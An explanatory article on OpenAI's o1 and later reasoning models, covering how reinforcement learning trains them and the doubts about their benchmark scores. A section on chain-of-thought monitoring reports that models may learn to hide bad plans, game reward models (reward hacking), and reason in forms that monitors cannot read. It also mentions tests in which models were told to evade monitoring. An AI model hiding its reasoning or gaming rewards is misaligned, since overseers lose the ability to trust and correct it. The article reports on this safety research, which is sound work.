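# Will Douglas Heaven on OpenAI's o1 and the rise of reasoning models

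## What Heaven wrote about o1, and what his colleague wrote

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions and to write. Until late 2024, most of these models answered at once. Asked how many days are between 12 September and 20 December, such a model would just give a number. A reasoning model first writes out the steps, adding the 18 days left in September, 31 in October, 30 in November and 20 in December to get 99. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. They take time and computing power to produce, but they make a right answer more likely on problems like this one.

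OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) said the models spend more time thinking before they respond, "much like a person would". According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a technical post from the same day, this behaviour came from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Through this training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when the first one failed. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary generated by the model.

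The name o1 covered more than one model, which has confused accounts of it ever since. In September, subscribers got o1-preview, an early version, and o1-mini, a smaller model that cost 80% less. ChatGPT's paying users could at first send o1-preview 30 messages a week, which OpenAI raised to 50 on 17 September. o1-preview could not browse the web or take uploaded files, and OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o, its existing general-purpose model, would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. Most of the headline scores that OpenAI published on launch day came from a stronger model, called plain o1, which was still in development. OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, alongside a new ChatGPT subscription at $200 a month (VentureBeat, 2024). Reviewers who tried "o1" in September were therefore using o1-preview, and the best results they could quote came from the unreleased model.

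Simon Willison, a software developer, published notes on the new models within hours of their release. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) described them as less simple than a step up from GPT-4o, because they brought major trade-offs in cost and performance in exchange for better "reasoning". Willison put that word in quotation marks, as Heaven later did.

### Two writers at one magazine

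Will Douglas Heaven is senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review and has a PhD in computer science. His colleague James O'Donnell, not Heaven, wrote the magazine's September 2024 case for o1, "Why OpenAI's new model is such a big deal," for its AI newsletter, The Algorithm.

O'Donnell began with a test that GPT-4o had failed, writing a short poem that used each letter only a set number of times. GPT-4o's responses had repeatedly included false assurances that the poems followed the rule. The new model did much better, though not perfectly. O'Donnell argued that most progress in language models had been in handling language, which left chatbots poor at the multistep work required in mathematics, coding and the sciences. He took o1 as one of the first signs that they might become useful to researchers in fields such as drug discovery and materials science. To explain the "big deal" in his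 title, he cited Matt Welsh, an AI researcher and the founder of the startup Fixie. Welsh told him that o1 brought chain-of-thought reasoning to a mass audience because the ability was built into the model, so users no longer needed separate tools for similar results. Welsh expected people to ask more of AI models as a result.

Welsh's point is partly about how OpenAI packaged existing techniques. People had for some time got earlier models to write out steps by asking for them, and programmers had built tools that gave a model one piece of a problem at a time. OpenAI trained o1 to write the steps without being asked. That is a real change for ordinary users who didn't know to ask, but it doesn't show how much the steps themselves had improved.

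Heaven appears to have written nothing about the September release. His November 2024 report on OpenAI's red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its faults, does not mention o1. The earliest assessment of the model under his name seems to be from January 2025. By then o1-preview had been in use for nearly four months, and OpenAI had released the full o1 and announced a successor. Heaven therefore had some hindsight that O'Donnell, who wrote within days of the launch, did not have.

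### "The buzz was justified"

The verdict is in one of the five entries in MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2025*, a list of trends by three writers who each signed their own entries. Heaven wrote the first, on computer-generated virtual worlds, and the second, "Large language models that 'reason'", which is the only one that can be quoted as his view of o1. In the third, Melissa Heikkilä wrote that scientists had tried o1 as a research aid, with encouraging results. O'Donnell wrote the last two, on national security and the chipmaker Nvidia, and neither deals with o1.

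Heaven opened with "The buzz was justified." He wrote that o1 had introduced a new paradigm in how large language models work, and that its successor, o3, had pushed the paradigm forward in almost every way and "just might reshape this technology for good".

Heaven used the word "paradigm" because OpenAI's new models work through an answer in steps, while most models, including GPT-4, give the first response they come up with, right or wrong. The new models break a tricky problem into simpler ones and try another route when one fails. He claimed only that this "can" make the technology more accurate, especially in mathematics, physics and logic. OpenAI's own tests support that qualification. People comparing anonymised answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some natural-language tasks.

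Heaven's description of the method is very close to OpenAI's. The simpler steps and the change of approach both appear in the company's September post. An outside journalist had little else to go on, because OpenAI had published few details of the training and kept the raw chains of thought hidden, except for o1-preview's on several problems it had chosen. His entry is therefore weak independent evidence of what happens inside o1. It is stronger as a judgement of what the release meant for the field, because by January other companies had begun to build similar models, and he could point to one, Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

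Heaven needed to qualify his claim about o3 with "just might", because his readers could not yet try the model and knew its strengths chiefly from OpenAI. The company had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the last day of a run of daily product announcements. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, covered the news for Fortune under a headline that also asked whether this was AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. OpenAI was offering early access to safety and security researchers, and everyone else had to wait until April.

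Heaven put quotation marks round "reason" in his heading and "reasoning" in the text, which let him use the industry's name for the technique without vouching for it. He added in brackets that "we know exactly how loaded that term is", and ended the entry by predicting more buzz about reasoning in the coming year, with the aside "we know, we know". He did not explain why the term is loaded, but it is easy to guess from OpenAI's announcement. In everyday English, reasoning is something people do with their minds, and the company relied on that sense when it likened the models to a person thinking a problem through. Outsiders could check only that the models produced more text before answering and were right more often on certain kinds of problem. Better scores do not settle much about whether that text amounts to reasoning in the human sense.

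He later became a little less cautious about the terminology. In June 2025 he wrote of "so-called large reasoning models", shortened the phrase to LRMs, and from then on used the abbreviation without comment.

### The flour and the Back button

Heaven thought the method was "crucial for agents". An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through websites. One early mistake can spoil every step after it. A program that can break the task into parts, and try a different action when the current one isn't working, has a better chance of recovering than one that can only give its first response. Heaven left most of this reasoning implicit and argued from an example.

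The example came from Google DeepMind, which announced a batch of products in December 2024. MIT Technology Review's *Google's new Project Astra could be generative AI's killer app* covered the launch and described Gemini 2.0, the company's latest family of models, as redesigned around the ability to control agents. One prototype was Mariner, an agent that browses the web. In a preview for the magazine, Megha Goel, a product manager at the company, gave Mariner a photo of Christmas cookies and asked it to find a recipe for cookies that looked like them. Mariner found one and began adding the ingredients to her online grocery basket, but it stalled because it could not determine which type of flour to pick.

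Mariner displayed its steps in a chat window, and Goel read the next one aloud, "I will use the browser's Back button to return to the recipe." Mariner went back, confirmed the flour and continued filling the basket. Heaven granted that clicking Back may sound basic, but he called this a remarkable moment because for "a mindless bot it's akin to rocket science".

One demonstration can show that something is possible. In this one, a program got stuck, wrote down an action that might fix the problem, took that action and finished the part of the job it had been stuck on, apparently without help. The stall makes the story more persuasive than a smooth run would have been, because companies don't usually plan for their products to get stuck in front of journalists. The program also did what it had written, which is some reason to think the text was guiding its action in this case.

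The cookie recipe illustrates well why agents need to work in steps, but it provides very little evidence about o1. A single run, on a task that a Google employee set, cannot show how often Mariner would recover from a mistake, and a shopper needs to know whether it gets the flour right nine times in ten or one time in ten. The episode also does not show that o1's kind of training was responsible. Heaven named Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking separately, as the Google model that uses the step-by-step approach, and he did not say that Mariner ran on it. A conventional model instructed to list its next action before taking it might also have found the Back button. Separating the two explanations would require running the same errands many times with a reasoning model and with an ordinary one.

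OpenAI soon connected the two ideas itself. When it released o3 to the public, OpenAI (2025) said it had trained the model to use tools such as web search and to decide when to use them.

### Later articles, and some dates to correct

Heaven continued to write about reasoning models in 2025 and 2026. At the end of January 2025, he wrote about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had published an account of how it built one. In June, his article for MIT Technology Review, *What's next for AI and math* (2025), surveyed how far such models had progressed in mathematics and what working mathematicians thought of them. In July, he profiled OpenAI's two heads of research, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki. The following spring, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported on the company's plan for an agent-based system that would tackle large problems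 by itself. The plan includes the company's work on reasoning models.

The mathematics article contains the closest thing in these pieces to an outside test of o1. Emily de Oliveira Santos, a mathematician at the University of São Paulo, told Heaven that she had tried GPT-4 on a topology problem when it came out, and that it could not write more than a few lines "without getting completely lost". She later gave the same problem to o1, which solved it. This is one mathematician's experience with one problem, and GPT-4 was an old model by the time o1 appeared, so the comparison overstates what the reasoning method alone added. Still, she picked the problem herself and could judge the answer, so her report usefully complements the company's scores.

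In the same passage, Heaven wrongly described o1 as "released in January". His January 2025 entry also mistakenly puts o3 two months after o1's September debut. The gap was 99 days, a little over three months. TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained* has the correct sequence, and OpenAI's pages confirm it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. That day, o3 replaced o1 in the model menu for most paying ChatGPT users, where the full o1 had been available for a little over four months.

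The two-month slip is harmless, but the January date could mislead because it would put o1's debut after the announcement of its successor and in the same month as the release of DeepSeek's rival model. OpenAI's first reasoning model had been in public use for four months before DeepSeek released its own and explained the training method.

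## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to work in steps

At the end of January 2025, Heaven used DeepSeek's published method for its reasoning model, R1, to explain to general readers how companies build such models. He described the training stages in order: pretraining, fine-tuning on human examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and reinforcement learning with automatic scoring.

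### From predicting text to checking answers

In pretraining, a model processes an enormous collection of documents and adjusts its internal settings to better predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's paper on its method. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question about boiling eggs, it may well continue with another question about eggs, because many web pages do.

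In fine-tuning on human examples, people write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them. Guo and colleagues saw two drawbacks for problems that take many steps: written solutions tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them, and a model that copies people is unlikely to find a method that people would not have used.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers instead of writing them. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer then trains the main model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well for tone and helpfulness but less well for a page of algebra, because a rater may prefer a confident, well-presented solution to a correct one, and checking every line takes an expert's time.

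Reasoning models go through a further stage of training in which a program scores their answers. If a question has a known answer, the program only has to compare the model's final answer with it. Nobody needs to read the steps in between, so the model can make millions of attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it tends to write on the way to right answers.

### What OpenAI claimed for o1, and what it kept back

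OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 habits such as correcting mistakes and changing approach, which fit this last stage. The company called the training "highly data-efficient" but did not name the algorithm or the data, and it hid most of the raw chains of thought.

The most informative evidence in OpenAI's technical post was a pair of charts showing o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad taken by strong US high school students. In one chart, accuracy rises as OpenAI uses more computing power for reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises as the trained model uses more test-time compute, the researchers' term for computing power used to answer questions.

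The compute axis is logarithmic in both charts, so each equal step along it multiplies the amount of compute. Along a straight line, each equal gain in accuracy therefore takes a larger increase in compute than the last. For example, if ten times as much compute raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, reaching 80% on the same line will take a hundred times the original amount. The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.

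A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for test-time compute with every question. The second chart therefore shows a trade-off for anyone using o1, since better answers would take longer and cost more. Both charts cover a single mathematics exam, so they don't show whether extra compute would help as much with other tasks, such as legal advice.

### One round of DeepSeek's training

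DeepSeek's paper gives the details that OpenAI left out, though the two companies may have used different methods. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced about a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics.

In each round, the model writes 16 answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program then scores every answer. In mathematics, an answer earns 1 if its final result matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The model can also earn a format reward by putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek placed no other constraint on the form of the reasoning.

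The algorithm next compares each answer with the rest of its group. It calculates a number called the advantage, A, from the answer's reward, r, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the rewards in the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the eight answers in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

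Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to unusual results, such as a rare success on a hard question or a rare failure on an easy one. If seven of the eight answers had been right, each right answer would have received about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. The full formula also limits how much the model can gain from a large change in any one update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

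Each training step covered 32 questions and 512 answers. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. It applied this procedure to V3-Base, with no fine-tuning on human examples first, and named the result R1-Zero. According to the revised version of the paper, the share of 2024 AIME questions the model answered correctly in a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, slightly above the score OpenAI had published for o1.

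R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. This is probably because answers that include a check or a second attempt are right more often, so the algorithm reinforces checking and trying again along with everything else in those answers. Guo and colleagues give an example in which an intermediate version of the model stops mid-equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts the problem again. They call this an "aha moment", and found that the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reasoning at a certain point in training.

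Reinforcement learning may have made such habits common more than it created them. The paper presents them as something the model developed by itself, and nobody wrote examples for this stage. But V3-Base's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and the paper acknowledges that some of the web pages held a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model had probably seen many worked solutions in which the writer stops and corrects an error.

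### Where Heaven's account was too simple

Heaven wrote that GRPO "makes an educated guess" in place of the second model that many older methods need, but the phrase fits the older methods better. In proximal policy optimization, the usual choice before GRPO, a second network about as large as the first predicts how much reward an answer will earn, and the algorithm judges the answer against that prediction. GRPO instead compares each answer with the average score of its group, and on questions with known answers, a program has checked every score in that average. The only guess is statistical, since 16 attempts give a rough estimate of how well the model usually does on a question.

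Heaven was right that the change saves money, but it may not do much more. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a set of mathematics problems, using a smaller model, GRPO did considerably better than the older method at its usual settings, but the older method did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO also has a drawback. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often have to generate far more answers per question, because the algorithm can compare an answer only with the others in its group.

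DeepSeek made R1 by starting again from V3-Base, although Heaven wrote that it trained R1-Zero further. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore used it as a source of examples. It had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions, kept the correct, readable answers, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more conversational style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a broader mixture of tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

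The scores of R1's intermediate versions show what each stage of training contributed. After the first fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring raised that to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. The last stage, which also rewarded answers that people would prefer, added less than two points on the AIME but raised the score from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how much people would like a model's answers. So the readable examples made R1 more pleasant to use, but most of its skill at mathematics came from the trial and error that Heaven rightly put at the centre of his explanation.

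### Why it needs checkable answers and a strong base model

DeepSeek chose training questions that its scoring program could grade. It used about 26,000 mathematics problems with definite answers, 17,000 programming problems whose solutions a computer could test, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to check them.

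No program can check writing or advice against a correct answer. A developer can use a reward model to score the attempts, but over a long run of training the main model tends to find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek had this problem, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on large software projects because the tests took so long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at that kind of work.

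Even a reliable check covers only the final answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, and the algorithm will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Over millions of answers, sound steps should be reinforced more often because they lead to right answers more often. But the method doesn't ensure that any particular chain of thought is valid, or that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

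People Heaven interviewed told him that the method needs a strong base model, and the formula for the advantage shows why. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about which answer was better. A model with a 15% chance of success on each try will produce at least one right answer in 16 tries about 93% of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, that figure falls below 2%, and nearly all the computing power is wasted. V3-Base could already answer some AIME questions before reinforcement learning began, so it had some right answers to learn from.

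OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described the company's discovery in similar terms in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023, "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". He and a colleague spent the night of those results at the office. By his account, they thought less about benchmarks or products than about the prospect of seeing machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime, and about how to alert other people to it.

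He was recalling this three years later, has a stake in the story, and gave no figures from the project. By his account, the work began more than a year before o1-preview reached the public. The word "unlocking" fits DeepSeek's conclusion that base models already have considerable potential for reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power can bring out.

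### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

In September 2024, OpenAI gave several reasons for showing users only a summary of o1's reasoning, among them user experience and competitive advantage. A rival could have used the full text to train its own model, a practice called distillation. The most interesting reason was safety. If the chain of thought is readable and faithful, developers can "read the mind" of the model and monitor it for signs that it is manipulating a user, for example.

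For this to work, OpenAI argued, developers must leave the chain of thought alone during training. If they penalise a model for writing down a bad plan, it may learn to carry out such plans without writing them down. If they score only the result, the model has no direct incentive to disguise its steps. But untouched reasoning may contain things a company would not want customers to see, and showing it would create pressure to clean it up. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had hidden the text mainly to protect it from that pressure, and secondarily to prevent distillation. The 2024 post had not ranked these reasons.

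DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered its performance. It also trained R1 on chains of thought rewritten in the first person, because users found them more engaging. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should. They cautioned that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects choices made by DeepSeek's engineers and does not show human-like intelligence.

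By 2025, monitoring models' chains of thought had support well beyond OpenAI. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in it alongside other safety methods. Their many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and OpenAI's Mark Chen. They also warned that the ability to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked companies to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

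### Reasoning that never reaches the page

One such decision caused an argument in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes its data through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. With recurrent depth, the data goes through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next token, so the model does more of its work in numbers that people cannot read.

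*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might take further. OpenAI disputed the original report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself remove the written chain of thought. The model may need to write fewer steps, but a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

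Raschka's point suggests that the difficulty goes beyond one design. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, though the evidence came largely from tests in which researchers had told it to evade monitoring. Pachocki gave three more general causes: models now mix their private reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise, they have become better at controlling what they write, and better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything down. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supported the last explanation, finding that base models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. The strong base models that make this kind of training possible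 therefore also depend less on written steps.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had got past the six-minute level. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

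## What o1's scores measured, and the doubts about them

A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so its score depends on how attempts are counted. OpenAI used two methods for most of o1's launch results. Single-try accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of questions a model gets right when it answers each one once. A majority vote of 64, or cons@64, is the share it gets right when it answers each question 64 times and only the most common answer counts.

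The figures below come from the appendix to OpenAI's technical post. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single try | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, single try | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
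| GPQA Diamond, majority vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |

O'Donnell's newsletter gave majority-vote scores for o1's accuracy, 83.3% in mathematics and 78% in science. ChatGPT gives users one answer to a question, so the single-try scores are a better guide to what they could expect. Both of O'Donnell's figures are also for o1 at its highest compute setting, not for o1-preview, the version his readers could try. The two models had similar scores on the science questions, but in mathematics o1-preview solved fewer than half the problems on a single try, while o1 solved about three-quarters.

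OpenAI opened its post by saying that o1 placed "among the top 500 students in the US" on the AIME. That claim is based on an average score of 13.9 out of 15, which is missing from the appendix. To get that score, OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers from o1 for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. The students each took the exam once, and with one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1.

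### When more attempts help

Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer will appear about 26 times and the most common wrong one about six times, so a vote among the attempts will almost certainly be right. But if one wrong answer turns up 50% of the time, it will appear about 32 times to the right answer's 26, and the vote will be right only about one time in five, half as often as a single attempt.

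AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary widely, and voting raised o1's score by nine points. GPQA questions have four options, so wrong answers are more likely to match. Voting added less than a point to o1's overall GPQA score, though it added about five points for each of the other two models. On the biology questions alone, it lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

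Allowing a model more attempts can raise its score considerably, as one of OpenAI's programming tests shows. OpenAI gave a version of o1 additional training in programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same rules as the contestants. The model had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. It had written many more programs than it could submit, and OpenAI estimated that submitting 50 at random would have earned only 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

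No contestant gets 10,000 submissions. The higher score shows that the model could produce a very good program among thousands of attempts, which is useful to someone who can reliably identify it. The contest's judging system can do that, but most programmers don't have such a complete way to check programs at work.

All of these tests also use questions that have a definite answer. The *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a safety report that OpenAI (2024) issued at launch, describes a test of social bias in which some questions do not give enough information to answer. On the questions with a clear answer, o1-preview got 94% right and GPT-4o 72%. But o1-preview was worse at recognising when a question couldn't be answered, correctly choosing "unknown" for only 63% of those questions, compared with 97% for GPT-4o.

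### Comparisons with people

O'Donnell quoted Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London, who advised caution about OpenAI's comparisons with human skill. He thought models and people approach mathematics problems so differently that it is very hard to compare them meaningfully.

The science result supports him. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 outscored them. But its average combined very uneven results across subjects. On a single try, o1 got 92.8% of the physics questions right, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some of the problems a PhD should be able to solve.

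In 2026, a claim that a model performed at a human level still meant little unless it named the task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which did very well on tests of reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%. Both companies have released stronger models since, and three people are a tiny sample, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 85 points.

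### Who writes the test, and who marks it

In Heaven's November 2024 article on red-teaming, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said that methods for evaluating language models were weak. He was talking about language models in general, not about o1.

Later checks of the tests support him. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions that developers often use to compare their models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model could lose marks for answering them correctly.

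Heaven also noted that OpenAI had marked its own work when it reported a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants there write proofs, which a judge has to assess, so it matters who the judge is. This objection applies less to o1's launch scores, because an AIME answer is a number and anyone could give the model the same problems once OpenAI had released it. OpenAI had more freedom over how much computing power to use, how many attempts to allow and which result to put first.

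### Chollet's puzzles

O'Donnell also noted that a right answer does not show whether the model reasoned its way there or started with enough stored knowledge to make the problem easy. He cited François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who had written that o1 still fell short in open-ended reasoning.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to separate the two. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules change from task to task, so remembering old problems should help little.

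o1-preview did poorly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which the foundation behind the test published the day after the launch, the model solved 21.2% of the public tasks and 18% of a set kept from public view. GPT-4o solved 9% and 5%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from Anthropic, solved 21% and 14%, and it took 0.3 minutes per task while o1-preview took 4.2. The training that had transformed OpenAI's mathematics scores had barely put it ahead of a rival without that training.

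ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from a model that could "memorize the answers" to one that could "memorize the reasoning". On this view, o1 did well on problems that needed steps like those it had been trained on, and poorly on problems that needed a new approach. This explanation fits the scores, but it was partly a guess because OpenAI had not disclosed what o1 was trained on.

Three months later, Chollet changed his mind about what these models could do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 solved 75.7% of the hidden tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". He had long argued that language models retrieve stored procedures and cannot combine them into new ones for an unfamiliar task. He thought OpenAI's o-series had removed that limit by searching through possible chains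 of thought.

OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public practice tasks, and later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. Chollet did not think o3 amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed a fair number of simple tasks. Fortune (2024) described his answer as "an unequivocal no". He expected o3 to score below 30% on a harder edition of the test, ARC-AGI-2, and proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

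Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in ARC-AGI-2's public contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. ARC Prize had meanwhile introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the goal and plan a route to it. Playing them is much closer to open-ended reasoning than answering an exam question is.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% in that setup and 62.7% in the standard one, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the same two features on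 an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraph, much as the company had led with o1's best case in 2024. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The standard setup puts a player at an odd disadvantage by making it forget the reasoning behind each move, and Astra's 62.7% with that setup was also a record. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested.

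In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. That score also came from the more generous setup. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

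Chollet was right about o1, but his doubt has become much harder to maintain about its successors. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, was impressed that Astra wrote down the games' rules in its own symbolic shorthand. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) did not accept the score as proof of AGI. He thought the main question was how robust the ability would be, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

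### What the extra thinking costs

O'Donnell's last reservation was price. Developers paid $15 per million input tokens for o1-preview, three times what they paid for GPT-4o. They also paid the higher output rate for the hidden chain of thought, so a hard question could cost far more than they would expect from the listed prices.

ARC Prize later estimated that in Chollet's tests, o3 cost about $26 per task at the lower computing setting and $4,560 at the higher one, while a person would solve a task for about $5. The higher setting used 172 times as much computing power and raised the score by 12 points.

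However, more reasoning does not always make a task more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning effort. At medium effort it cost about $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model took more moves to finish the games. The price per token therefore doesn't reliably predict the total cost of a long task.

### The best answer and the usual answer

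Marcus's question about robustness had a partial answer by the end of November. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They looked for questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, and grouped them into families of four close variants.

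The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. Chance explains much of that drop, since a model that fails at random on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unattended. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

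Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide what it can do reliably. OpenAI's results with 1,000 samples on the AIME and 10,000 submissions at the programming olympiad are extreme examples, because both show what a model can achieve when something else picks out its best work. A measure of reliability would have shown readers in 2024 how many AIME problems o1 solved on every attempt.

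### Whether to call it reasoning

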